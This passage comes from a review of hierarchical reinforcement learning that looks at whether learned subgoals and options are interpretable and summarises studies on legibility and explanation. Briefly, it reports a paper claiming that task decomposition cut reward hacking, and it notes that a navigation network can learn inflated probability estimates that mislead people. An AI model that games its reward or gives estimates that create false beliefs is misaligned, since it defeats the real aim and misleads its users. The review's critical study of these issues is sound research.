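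Results on simulated robots were more mixed. Allowing switching raised the success rate of HAC, one of the learners in the Minecraft comparison, from 49.1% to 72.1% in one task with random disturbances. In three others, the gain was two to three percentage points. In a running task, agents that continued training with switching scored 2,269 rather than 2,257 when they had two options, and 2,268 rather than 2,111 when they had eight. Scores varied by 500 to 700 points between runs, so this is weak evidence of a benefit.

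Options can also stop too readily. Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, note that neural agents that learn their own options often learn ones that last a single step, and that a small penalty for stopping can discourage this.

Switching also makes an option less useful for predicting what a robot will do. An observer who knows that the robot is getting the steel key can predict its next five steps if it always finishes its options, but if it can switch, the prediction holds only until a better opportunity comes up. An observer who also knows that the robot needs the key to open a locked door can expect it to stop going for the key when somebody opens the door.

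### Option kernels

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose options that maximize the probability of achieving a goal without breaking a constraint. The designer supplies two functions instead of a reward. For each state and action, $f_g(s,a)$ is the probability of achieving the goal, and $f_c(s,a)$ is the probability of not breaking a constraint. The best chance of success from a state, which they call its feasibility, is

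$$\kappa(s) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1-f_g) f_c \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, \kappa(s') \Big].$$

The agent either achieves the goal now without breaking a constraint, or continues from the next state, having neither achieved the goal nor broken a constraint. If several actions give the same chance of success, the agent chooses the one that is fastest on average.

Ringstrom and Schrater call their equations option kernel Bellman equations. As well as a policy, they produce an option kernel, which gives the probability of each way the option can end, together with the place and time. For the one-step version of "get the steel key", the kernel has success with probability 0.9 and failure with probability 0.1, both at step 1. The kernel for opening the door has success with probability 0.8 and failure with probability 0.2. Combining the two gives a kernel for the whole plan:

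| Outcome | Step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to get the key | 1 | 0.10 |
| The robot fails to open the door | 2 | 0.18 |
| The robot gets the box | 2 | 0.72 |

In general, the planner combines kernels by adding up over every state and time at which the first option can end:

$$\eta_{12}(s'',t \mid s) = \sum_{s'} \sum_k \eta_2(s'',t-k \mid s')\, \eta_1(s',k \mid s).$$

A discounted value doesn't contain this information. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.729 could mean certain success after a three-step delay or immediate success with probability 0.729. The kernel distinguishes these cases, which matters if the robot's battery is running out or an engineer wants to know where the plan is likely to fail.

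In the main example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend across a mountain range. A sleeping bear guards the key to the mountain pass, and the badger must get the key before the honey and flowers because their smell would wake the bear. The badger also has to drink at a lake to stay alive. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.95. The best plan succeeds with probability 0.3 and breaks a constraint with probability 0.7, and the kernels show where the risks come from.

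A single table for this problem would need a row for every combination of position, thirst and items carried. Ringstrom and Schrater avoid this by solving the parts separately. If the badger doesn't drink on its way to the key, its thirst during the walk depends only on how long the walk takes, so the planner can work out the walk once and use its duration to predict the badger's thirst. The planner can also check the rules about items without considering the map. Those rules make success impossible if the badger takes the honey before the key, so the planner can discard every plan that starts that way.

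Combined options can shorten the search further. In another example, an agent earns a dollar each time it collects passengers from two hotels and takes them to the airport, and it needs ten dollars. With three options at each step, there are about 206 trillion possible sequences of 30 subgoals. If a whole trip becomes a fourth option, the agent needs only ten choices, which gives about a million possible sequences.

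Ringstrom and Schrater's equations support a narrower conclusion than their claim that maximizing reward is at odds with composing and interpreting plans. The equation for $\kappa$ has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, with $f_g f_c$ as the expected reward and $(1-f_g)f_c$ as the chance of continuing. With a single goal, no constraints and no discount, $\kappa$ is the continuation value used throughout the locked-room example. The important difference from reward maximization is the kernel, which preserves the outcomes and times that a single value combines.

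The method searches for a fixed sequence of options, which limits it when chance plays a large part. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that this search is enough to find an optimal plan only for deterministic problems with a suitable set of options. When events are random, the badger might do better by seeing how long the previous walk took before deciding whether to visit the lake. The separate solutions also rely on the badger avoiding anything that would change its thirst or items before it reaches its current goal.

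Separate goals avoid the "have a key" problem because each place where the agent can pick something up gets its own option. The kernels also contain some of the numbers needed for a causal explanation. They show how much reaching a subgoal helps under the chosen plan, but the strict causal test also covers every other policy.

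## Hierarchical agents that learn their own subgoals

In most of the methods described so far, a person supplies the subgoals, the variables that define them, or the rewards for reaching them. Neural hierarchical agents can learn their own subgoals. A person can recognise a learned subgoal only if it can be described in ordinary words, and the description is useful only if the agent usually achieves what it describes. An agent can perform well even if its subgoals meet neither condition, so training for performance alone may not produce recognisable subgoals.

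### Managers and workers

One common design goes back to feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in the early 1990s. A higher level, the manager, sets a target at regular intervals, and a lower level, the worker, chooses the actions. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) uses a typical modern version. Every ten steps, the manager outputs a vector $g_t$ that gives the desired change in the state, so the target is $s_t + g_t$. The worker receives more reward the closer it gets to the target, and the manager receives the reward for the task.

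Suppose a robot stands at position (2, 1) and the manager emits (4, 0). The target is (6, 1). If the worker moves one cell to the right, the remaining vector is

$$s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} = (2,1) + (4,0) - (3,1) = (3,0).$$

A person can read this vector because its numbers are positions on a floor plan. Other managers output vectors in a learned space, where individual numbers may not have a meaning.

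Even when the manager's target vector is readable, it may not show where the robot will go. The manager's reward depends on where the worker ends up, whether or not that is the target. If the worker always stops one cell short, the manager can learn to set targets one cell too far away, in places the robot never visits. Two older systems deal with unreliable workers. HIRO, from 2018, changes the recorded targets of failed attempts to match what the worker did. HRAC restricts the manager to targets that the worker can reach within a few steps.

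Srivastava and Jerath's method, S3 (Stable Subgoal Selection), makes the manager prefer targets with predictable results. A network learns to predict where the worker will be ten steps after receiving a target. It outputs a probability distribution with several peaks, because the same target can lead to quite different outcomes. The method then shapes the manager's reward with the potential

$$\Phi(s_t, g_t) = -\beta\, \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t+10} \mid s_t, g_t),$$

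where the trace of the covariance matrix, $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}$, is the sum of the variances of the coordinates and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the worker, sent to a narrow doorway, ends up either in it or 4 metres short of it with equal probability. The variance is then 4. If it always lands within half a metre of a nearby junction, the variance there is at most 0.25, so the junction gets a smaller penalty. (This potential depends on the chosen subgoal as well as the state, so the original theorem about potential-based shaping does not cover it directly. Srivastava and Jerath rely on a later extension.)

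They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with five training runs of 5 million steps for each task. The table shows average success rates.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross over it | 37% | 6% | 0% |
| Push a block out of the way and reach the goal | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| Find the way through a maze | 83% | 79% | 83% |

Only the first task shows a clear advantage. In the second, the standard error of HRAC's average is as large as the average. With five runs, this means one run succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did.

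In the first task, the manager's subgoals cluster around the place where the robot crosses the gap, which makes sense to an observer. In the second, the robot follows a smooth arc to the left of the block, but the subgoals are scattered around the block and criss-cross from run to run, so someone who saw only the subgoals would expect the robot to zigzag.

### Options that collapse

An agent can also learn its options end to end, with the task reward training every part of the hierarchy at once. The best-known example is the option-critic (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017), which learns what each option does, when it stops and which one to choose. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) says that such methods often converge to degenerate options. According to *Interpretable Meta-Policies for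 Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), options may come to overlap, or the agent may use only one. Arumugam and colleagues noted that options can also shrink to single actions.

The task reward does little to prevent this. In the version of the locked room where the steel key hangs four cells down the corridor, the robot could use one option for all six steps, one option to reach the key and another for the door, or a new option at every step. All three hierarchies succeed with probability 0.72, but only the second corresponds to "get the key, then open the door". Klissarov and colleagues point out that single actions can always represent an optimal policy, so an agent with enough training does not need longer options.

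Longer options can still speed up learning. To keep them from collapsing, recent systems train them on some signal other than the task reward.

### Subgoals that depend on a few features

Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, use novelty as that signal. They estimate novelty as roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen similar states. A state it has seen 100 times scores about 0.1, and a state it has seen once scores 1.

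Many earlier agents treated a whole state as the subgoal. An agent that had once picked up a cup from a cluttered table would also try to recreate the position of everything else on the table. If ten other objects could each be in two places, "hold the cup" would become 1,024 separate subgoals.

Bagaria and colleagues instead look for the part of the image that made a state novel:

1. Find the most novel image in a run, and one or more familiar images from the same run.
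2. Divide the novel image into candidate features, such as objects.
3. Replace one feature at a time with its counterpart from a familiar image, and measure how far the novelty falls.
4. Keep the features that cause a large fall, and build a classifier that checks only those.

The classifier then serves as the stopping rule for a new option and the reward for training it. Suppose opening a door raises novelty from 0.2 to 0.9. If restoring the door to closed lowers novelty to 0.3, while restoring the old score display lowers it only to 0.88, the classifier depends on the door and not on the score.

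Replacing features one at a time can fail when either of two features alone would make an image novel, because replacing just one changes little and the method discards both. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers therefore approximated Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

The experiments compared the agent with two learners without a hierarchy, one of which explored by seeking novelty, and with a version of the agent that accepted a subgoal only when the whole image matched. The agent had the best final performance in all three test environments: a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, a taxi task and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The image-matching version beat both learners without a hierarchy in the key task, but did worse than the novelty-seeking learner in the other two environments.

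An agent that reaches its subgoals more often also explores more, so it may find better subgoals. To control for this, the researchers gave both versions the same fixed set of novel images from *Montezuma's Revenge*. Over four runs, the agent with selective classifiers finished with about 1,100 points per game on average, and the image-matching agent scored 0. That baseline requires two images to be almost identical in every pixel, so a looser measure of similarity might have done better.

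The selective subgoals also carry over between rooms. One classifier responds whenever the player is in a certain part of the screen, regardless of the room's layout, the enemies or the score. The median classifier in *Montezuma's Revenge* responded to about 71 different states.

Many of these subgoals are easy to put into words. In the key task, one is to enter the locked room that contains the ball, wherever the key is and whether or not the door is open. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one is to have the sword near the skulls. Others are stranger, such as picking up a key with exactly one life left. Some depend on moving enemies, which the agent can't control. The researchers interpreted these subgoals by looking at the parts of the image each classifier uses. The number of options levelled off at about 200, so a complete list would be a long explanation even if every item were clear.

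A subgoal of this kind is also no more likely to cause success than any other new event. The first time the robot in the locked room takes the steel key, the lamp lights up, and the image may be novel because of the lit lamp. The replacement test finds the cause of the novelty, but that cause does not necessarily help the robot get the box.

### Options without an end point

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses the Laplacian values described in the previous section, which change slowly between neighbouring states. Its agent, Wayfarer, estimates several sets of these values from the screen while it plays. For each set it learns two options, one that raises the value and one that lowers it. Wayfarer also learns to infer from a pair of images which action it took, which steers the estimates towards things it can influence. Without this second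 task, an option might earn reward just because a clock ticked.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that are especially hard for learning agents, with five runs of 200 million frames per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, Wayfarer's median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It outperformed two established learners that also play one copy of a game at a time, and it matched DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays several copies at once. In a test of 100 million frames, learning options multiplied the median score by 2.51 and the mean by 1.21.

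To see what the options do, the researchers switched off the rule that stops them. In *Private Eye*, one option travels through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. After 6% of the training, it already led to a gun that the player needs. Reaching the gun with single actions takes about 600 correct decisions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one option moves right and climbs down ladders, and another moves left along ropes. The agent had learned both in the first room, and they also worked in rooms it had never seen.

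"Go right and down the ladders" is a good description, but it names a direction instead of a subgoal. In normal play, a Wayfarer option stops at random, with the same probability at every step. If that probability were 0.05, an option would last 20 steps on average, wherever the agent was by then. The descriptions also cover a few options the researchers selected, so we don't know how many of the others a person could name.

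In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent strongly preferred options soon after it discovered a room and relied more on single actions once the room was familiar. Naming the options would therefore explain its exploration better than its play in familiar rooms.

### Mixtures of named rewards

In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) use five rewards that people can understand. Their agent plays *NetHack*, a long dungeon game, and is rewarded for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience. The higher level gives each reward one of three weights, which makes 243 possible mixtures, and chooses how many steps to pursue the mixture, from 1 to 128. The lower level then tries to maximize the weighted sum.

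An earlier method, SOL, picks one reward at a time. The new method learned more slowly at first, but it overtook SOL and an agent without a hierarchy after about 5 billion steps and was still ahead at 40 billion. It was the only agent to visit both of the early branches of the dungeon regularly. It generally improved as the researchers added rewards, while SOL got worse.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helps their agent by improving exploration. The usual explanation is that a higher level can plan further ahead, but when they tested this by changing the higher level's discount factor, it made little difference. Even with a factor close to 0.99, which gives most of the weight to roughly the next 100 steps, the agent beat the best one without a hierarchy, whose factor of 0.9995 corresponds to about 2,000 steps.

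Each weight has a clear meaning, but a mixture may not. A viewer who sees "eat" knows what to expect, but "eat, with half as much weight on armour and on going upstairs" could produce many kinds of behaviour. Matthews and colleagues note that a mixture can lead to behaviour that neither of its rewards would produce alone. A mixture also doesn't specify a state that would count as success.

### Subgoals inside a sequence model

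Kobayashi and colleagues use subgoals that are represented inside a neural network. They first trained models to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a given order. One set of experts moved around a grid, and another controlled the simulated Ant robot. The data contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoal labels, yet the models formed an internal estimate of which location the expert was heading for.

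The researchers then changed the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If $e$ is the vector of activations at a middle layer, a controller replaces it with

$$e + Ue,$$

where $U$ is a matrix. They trained one matrix for each subgoal while leaving the original model unchanged. With "red" switched on, for instance, the model chooses actions that take the agent to the red location. By switching the matrices on in the right order, the researchers could make the agent complete longer sequences than it had seen in training, in new orders, with a high success rate.

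Next, they removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, reads the activations, produces a short code and converts it into a matrix. A switch either keeps the current matrix or replaces it. During this stage, the metacontroller sees the whole of each recorded sequence, including later steps, so it can learn where one stretch of behaviour ends and the next begins. It learned matrices that each take the agent to a meaningful location, and it kept each one in place for many steps.

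Reinforcement learning can then choose codes instead of individual actions. Kobayashi and colleagues report that this method solved tasks with rare rewards that ordinary training of the same model failed to solve. It also beat CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method.

The subgoal here is a change to a network. If $e$ had 256 numbers, $U$ would have 65,536 entries, and nobody could tell from them that the agent was going to the red location. People can recognise the subgoal only by its effects. That was easy in these tasks because the designers had built them from coloured locations and knew what to look for. In a task without a known set of possible subgoals, someone would have to watch what each code does and name it, as Lintunen and Machado did with their options.

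### Systems built to be readable

Emunds and colleagues start with the names. Their system, NEXUS, uses a language model to read a game's manual, propose skills and write a reward function for each. A person checks the results and corrects them where necessary. Neural networks learn the skills, and a short set of rules chooses between them. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, the rules are:

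1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A second version uses rules only to decide which skills are allowed and lets a network choose among them. A third has no rules and leaves the choice entirely to a network.

Emunds and colleagues counted the rules to measure how easily a person could follow them. They compared NEXUS with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual actions.

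| System | Rules | Conditions in the rules | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules and network | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

These counts cover different amounts of behaviour. NUDGE's rules explain every action, while NEXUS's rules explain only the choice of skill, and networks control the steering. In the version of NEXUS that combines rules with a network, the rules only partly explain that choice.

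Over six runs per method, NEXUS scored about as well as or better than learners without a hierarchy, and made more progress on the tasks in the games' manuals. In *Seaquest*, the other learners mostly shot enemies for points, while NEXUS also rescued divers. When the researchers removed the enemies, the other learners still did poorly at rescuing divers, but the two versions with rules improved. These results depend on the accurate information about on-screen objects that the researchers supplied.

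Describing a system as a hierarchy doesn't make it readable. *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) describes a language model made of a planner, a coordinator and four executors, and calls the model's subtasks interpretable. But the planner's goals are embeddings, which are vectors that a network has learned. The coordinator passes them to the executors, and the researchers draw diagrams of the activity afterwards.

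They report that splitting a task into 12 to 25 steps led to 34% less reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score at the expense of the real aim. The evidence is thin. They trained the model on 1,000 examples from a dataset of chatbot conversations and tested it on 50, with at most about 25 in any category of reward hacking. They acknowledge that the number of steps is only correlated with the reduction, and that limits on the model's capacity might explain it. They didn't test whether anyone can interpret the planner's vectors.

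### Whether readability costs performance

Klissarov and colleagues credit only some hierarchical methods with interpretability. They support this with an example, a robot that plans to "reach the stairs", rather than a test with people. They also distinguish between labelling options with goals, which have a meaning from the start, and labelling them with codes that a network learns, which only have to differ between behaviours. By this standard, the skills in NEXUS are readable by design, while the codes of Kobayashi and colleagues become readable only after someone has watched the behaviour each one produces.

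The evidence in the newer papers also comes mostly from inspection. Bagaria and colleagues looked at image features, and Lintunen and Machado watched options run. Emunds and colleagues counted rules and left a user study for later. Any comparison of readability with performance therefore depends on judging which version is easier to describe.

With that caveat, the two don't consistently pull apart. Three of the papers compare versions of an agent that differ mainly in how they represent or choose subgoals:

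| Easier to describe | Harder to describe | Which performed better |
|---|---|---|
| A few features of an image | The whole image | The few features |
| Rules that choose a skill | A network that chooses a skill | Similar scores in the original games; rules in *Seaquest* without enemies |
| One named reward at a time | A mixture of named rewards | The mixture |

In the first comparison, leaving out irrelevant details lets the agent reach the subgoal in more situations and gives the reader a shorter description. In the second, the rules had little downside because the designers already knew which skills the games required. But fixed rules can be too rigid. In a simplified version of *Kangaroo*, the agent that used only rules performed worse, while the one that combined rules with a network remained effective.

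The conflict appears in the third comparison, where the agent benefits from behaviour that has no simple name. Wayfarer's shift from options to single actions may be another example, since single actions allow finer control than "go right and down the ladders". S3's scattered subgoals are weaker evidence, because its success rate in that task was hardly better than HRAC's.

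## Whether people understand plans stated as intermediate goals

Most evidence on readability so far comes from researchers inspecting their own agents. Fewer studies test other people, and these don't all measure the same thing, because "interpretable" can mean at least three things.

| Meaning | What a person sees | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The subgoal has a name | A state, or a group of states | Can the person say what the agent is trying to bring about? |
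| The plan supports prediction | A description of the plan | Can the person say what the agent will do next, or after a change? |
| The behaviour is legible | The agent's movements, with no explanation | Can the person tell where the agent is heading? |

An agent can meet one of these standards and fail the others. "Get a key" is a clear name, but someone who hears it can't predict which key the robot will take. If the robot walks up the middle of the corridor and turns towards the steel key at the last moment, people watching can't tell which key it is heading for until it turns, even if its plan is easy to describe.

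### Behaviour that reveals its aim

In robotics, the legibility of a movement is the probability that an observer would assign to the robot's true goal after seeing part of the movement. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, extend this idea to MDPs. They score an action $a$ in state $s$ by how strongly it points to goal $g$ among all the goals the robot might have:

$$L_g(s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_h \exp\big(\beta\, Q_h(s,a)\big)}.$$

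Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the best discounted return after taking action $a$ if the goal is $g$. The sum is over all possible goals $h$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the score more sensitive to differences in value.

Suppose the steel and brass keys both hang four cells ahead of the robot, with the steel key two cells to the left and the brass key two cells to the right. Reaching the chosen key earns a reward of 1, nothing goes wrong on the way, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$.

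| First move | Value if the goal is steel | Value if the goal is brass | Score for steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Right | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

Forward and left are equally good first moves towards the steel key, but only left shows which key the robot is heading for. Faria and colleagues score how clearly a move shows the goal and use this score as the reward in a new MDP, which ordinary planning methods can solve.

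The score depends on the robot's position as well as its action. If the two keys were ten cells apart and the robot stood between them, two cells from the steel key, a step towards the brass key would still score 0.92 for steel, because the steel key would still be much closer. Someone watching that step would probably think the robot was heading for the brass key. An earlier method by Miura and colleagues models how an observer's beliefs change over the whole history of movements, but it is much slower. In most tests on mazes with more than 100 states, it failed to finish 40 to 60% of the problems within two hours each, while the simpler method always finished.

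Faria and colleagues tested legibility online with 150 people. Each person watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas, and stopped each video when they thought they knew which one. One group watched a robot following legible policies, and the other watched a robot following ordinary optimal policies. The legible group guessed correctly 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the optimal group. They also took less time (15.7 seconds against 18.2) and were slightly more confident (6.1 against 5.8 on a seven-point scale). The time difference is hard to interpret, because a wrong guess was recorded as taking the full length of the video, so a group with fewer mistakes would look faster even if everyone stopped at the same moment.

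The coloured areas were final goals, but movement alone may not be enough to show what an intermediate goal is for. If the locked room contains both a box and a vase, a robot needs the same key to fetch either one. When the two are equally far from the door, every move on the way to the key scores 0.5 for the box, whatever route the robot takes. Its movement can make it clear that it is getting the key, but somebody has to explain which object the key is for.

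### Showing people the states a policy heads for

A legible policy changes what the agent does. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy alone and look for states that would help people understand it. Their method, Strategic State Explanations, has three steps:

1. Draw a graph of the policy's moves with the logarithmic lengths used earlier for route planning, so that the shortest path between two states is the one the policy is most likely to follow.
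2. Group states that likely paths connect well.
3. In each group, pick the state that lies on the most paths out of the group. Add further states if they are far enough apart and improve the result.

Suppose that A, B, C and D form one group on the seven-place map from the section on options, and that the most likely paths are the shortest ones. Nine paths lead from A, B and C to the three places outside the group, and all nine go through D. Only the six that start at A or B go through C, so the method picks D.

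This measure resembles betweenness, but it counts the paths that one policy takes. Neither measure tests for causes, and the doormat would score well on this one.

In a grid of four rooms, the method recovered the rooms almost perfectly and picked out their doorways. In the two rooms next to the goal room, it ranked the doorway into the goal room first. It also distinguished between two agents in a task with a key and a door. In the chosen states, the agent that had to unlock the door faced the key and then picked it up, while the agent whose door was already unlocked faced the door and then went through.

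Luss and colleagues also tried showing the states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap in value between the best and worst actions. They used a small version of Pac-Man with an agent that earned rewards for food and lost points for eating the pill that makes the ghost edible. The states with the largest gaps were boards with Pac-Man right next to the pill. A mistake there loses points, but the agent isn't trying to reach these boards, so they are misleading as intermediate goals.

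Researchers ran a user study with two Pac-Man agents, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants looked at explanations and guessed which agent each one described, or answered "unclear". Some explanations showed strategic states, and others were drawings of the rules in a decision tree that imitated the agent. Of 37 responses, the researchers removed five that were probably duplicates. The remaining 32 participants, who had technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily AI experts, answered ten questions about each kind of explanation. They were significantly more accurate with the strategic states (p = 0.01) and called fewer than 5% of those explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the drawings.

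The result shows that people can work out an agent's aim from states it passes through. The study didn't test whether they could have predicted its next move. It's also unclear how much the choice of states mattered. One group of explanations showed complete boards and the other showed regions highlighted by rules, so people may simply find complete boards easier to read. Adding a set of randomly chosen boards would have separated the effect of the format from the effect of the choice of states.

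### Deciding how much to tell people

*Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) studies what a robot should say when its plan surprises the person it is helping. In the task, a robot guides a trapped person out of an office building damaged by an earthquake. The person expects to take the usual route, but there may be locked doors, broken glass or a fire.

The robot starts with a general explanation, such as "the power is out". It gives details only if the person still doesn't understand, for example that the power cut has locked a door and stopped the lift. The researchers group the ten possible changes to the building under five headings, so the robot can plan its explanation over 32 combinations of headings instead of 1,024 combinations of changes.

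The study recruited 68 people online and used 54 of the responses, covering ten scenarios. After each explanation, participants wrote what they thought the robot intended and would do next, and said whether its actions matched their expectations. The robot's actions included a few random ones, inserted for people to question. The study compared the method with two earlier ones, which either spread the details through the plan or presented them in an order that is easy to follow.

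| Measure | General first | Spread through the plan | Ordered details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's responses | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions people questioned, when 3 of 36 were questionable | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

People also reported less mental effort with the hierarchical explanations. The number of actions they questioned suggests that they knew better what to expect, though an average close to three doesn't prove that they questioned the right three. The method also gave fewer than half as many explanations as the others, so brevity may have helped as much as the hierarchy. "The power is out" is a reason for the plan, not a state the robot is meant to bring about, so the study is only indirect evidence about intermediate goals.

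Sometimes a person wants to know why the robot didn't choose a different subgoal. In *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, Stein answers this question for a robot exploring a building it can't fully see. Each subgoal is an opening into unexplored space. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the chance that each opening leads to the goal, the cost of reaching the goal if it does, and the cost of finding out that it doesn't.

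Suppose one of two corridors leads to the goal. The left route would be 20 metres long and the right route 30, and exploring a dead end costs 10. If the robot gives the left corridor a probability of 0.3, the expected costs are:

- left first: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (10 + 30) = 34
- right first: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × (10 + 20) = 30

The robot goes right. The left corridor would become the better choice if its probability rose above 0.5, so a useful explanation is "It would have gone left if it had thought the left corridor more than 50% likely to lead to the goal, instead of 30%." Stein's method finds such statements by adjusting the network until the robot's preference changes. It then reports only the estimates, typically four, that contributed most to the change.

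Stein tested these explanations without human participants. In simulated university buildings, a robot trained with the same adjustment procedure travelled 9.1% less on average than one using a planner that didn't learn, while a robot using a network trained without the procedure travelled 5.1% less. Stein also took 50 runs in which the robot had done especially badly and made the change that an explanation proposed. This corrected the robot's behaviour in 37 runs when the change used four estimates, and in 43 when it used all of them. So the explanations contain enough information to improve the robot's behaviour, but a computer with full knowledge of the building chose which corridor to ask about.

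The estimates can also mislead people. Stein warns that the network may learn to overestimate an opening's chance of leading to the goal if this improves the robot's route. A person who hears "70% likely" would then understand the statement but form a false belief about the corridor.

### Subgoals that people leave unstated

People also give robots incomplete instructions. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study subgoals that people don't mention because they think the robot can't avoid them. In one of their examples, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they would like to see. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so a robot that knows about it may take them to the museum underground, without walking through the city centre.

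The same thing could happen in the locked room. The owner wants the box and also wants the door left open for somebody else, but asks just for the box, believing that the door is the only way in. If the robot climbs through the window, the owner gets the box but the door stays locked.

Tulli and colleagues give the robot and the user separate MDPs that differ only in where actions can lead. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck state in the user's model that the user wants the robot to visit. The robot doesn't know the user's exact model, but it has a set of possible ones. It can ask the user whether a particular state matters, and Tulli and colleagues assume the user always answers correctly.

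To find candidate intermediate goals, the robot first looks for bottlenecks in each possible user model. It assigns the goal a reward, say 1, and the state being tested a larger penalty, say −2. If some route avoids the state, the best plan takes that route and has a positive value. If every route goes through the state, no plan can score above 0. In the owner's model, which has no window, going through the door gives −2 + 1 = −1 before discounting, so the best plan is to stay put. In the robot's model, going through the window gives 1, so the door isn't a bottleneck.

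Random outcomes can make this test wrongly identify a state as a bottleneck. For example, if an action leads directly to the goal 10% of the time and through the tested state 90% of the time, its expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. This makes the state look unavoidable when it isn't. The method therefore lets the planner choose the outcome of every action, so here it would choose the direct route to the goal. This doesn't change which states are bottlenecks, because that depends on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. For the same reason, even an infinite set of user models reduces to a finite number of cases.

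The robot checks whether one policy can guarantee visiting all these bottlenecks on the way to the goal. It adds a record of visited bottlenecks to the state and gives a reward only if the record is complete at the end. It then runs a second test, using a penalty, to confirm that the resulting policy never reaches the goal without visiting them all. If the full set is impossible, the robot drops one bottleneck at a time until it finds sets that it can achieve but that would become impossible if any other bottleneck were added.

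**Choosing the questions.** If the robot can visit every candidate, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise, it should first ask about any candidate that it can't reach at all. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order minimizes the expected number of questions. If the user answers "yes", no policy can satisfy them, so the robot stops asking. If the user answers "no", the robot has ruled out a candidate that it would have had to ask about eventually. For the remaining candidates, the robot solves another MDP in which the actions are questions.

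Suppose there are four candidates on the way to the museum. Both tram lines start at the town square. One passes the bridge and the other passes the market, and the tourist can take only one of them. The ferry port is closed. If the tourist is equally likely to want or not want each stop, independently, the expected numbers of questions are:

| Strategy | Expected questions |
|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 4 |
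| Ask about the bridge first, then choose well | 2.25 |
| Ask about the port first, then choose well | 1.75 |

The robot never asks about the square because it will go there anyway. In other cases, the robot could detour to a place the user doesn't care about, because the method penalizes questions far more than extra steps.

Tulli and colleagues used four kinds of grid to compare their strategy with asking about every bottleneck. Puddles and some rocks carry penalties, and other rocks carry rewards.

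| Grid | States | Questions, targeted | Questions, all | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 16 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 22.0% |
| Maze | 36 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 35.6% |
| Maze | 64 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 71.9% |
| Four rooms | 16 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.0% |
| Four rooms | 36 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 13.3% |
| Four rooms | 64 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0% |
| Puddles | 16 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 26.7% |
| Puddles | 36 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 40.7% |
| Rocks | 16 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 41.1% |
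| Rocks | 36 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 33.7% |

The 0% for the smallest four-room grid looks like an error, because the average fell from 3.7 questions to 2.0. With 64 states, puddles and rocks gave results similar to the maze. The four rooms had few bottlenecks at that size (1.6 on average, compared with 5.8 in the maze), so few questions could be saved. Each setting had only three runs, and the results varied widely. None of the reported p-values for the 36-state grids is below 0.05.

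The computation is also slow. Twelve candidates produce 4,096 possible sets, and narrowing down the candidates took more than five minutes in the 64-state grids on a server with 64 processor cores. A user might prefer answering a dozen questions to waiting that long.

The user study had 54 participants. Each saw two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single targeted question, and then chose which to buy. Overall, 37 people (68.5%) chose the robot that asked one question (p = 0.009).

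| Scenario | Questions from the thorough robot | Chose the targeted robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| City tour, with an unstated wish to pass the port | 22 | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 0.03 |
| Office coffee, with an unstated wish for dark roast | 5 | 17 of 26 (65.4%) | 0.16 |

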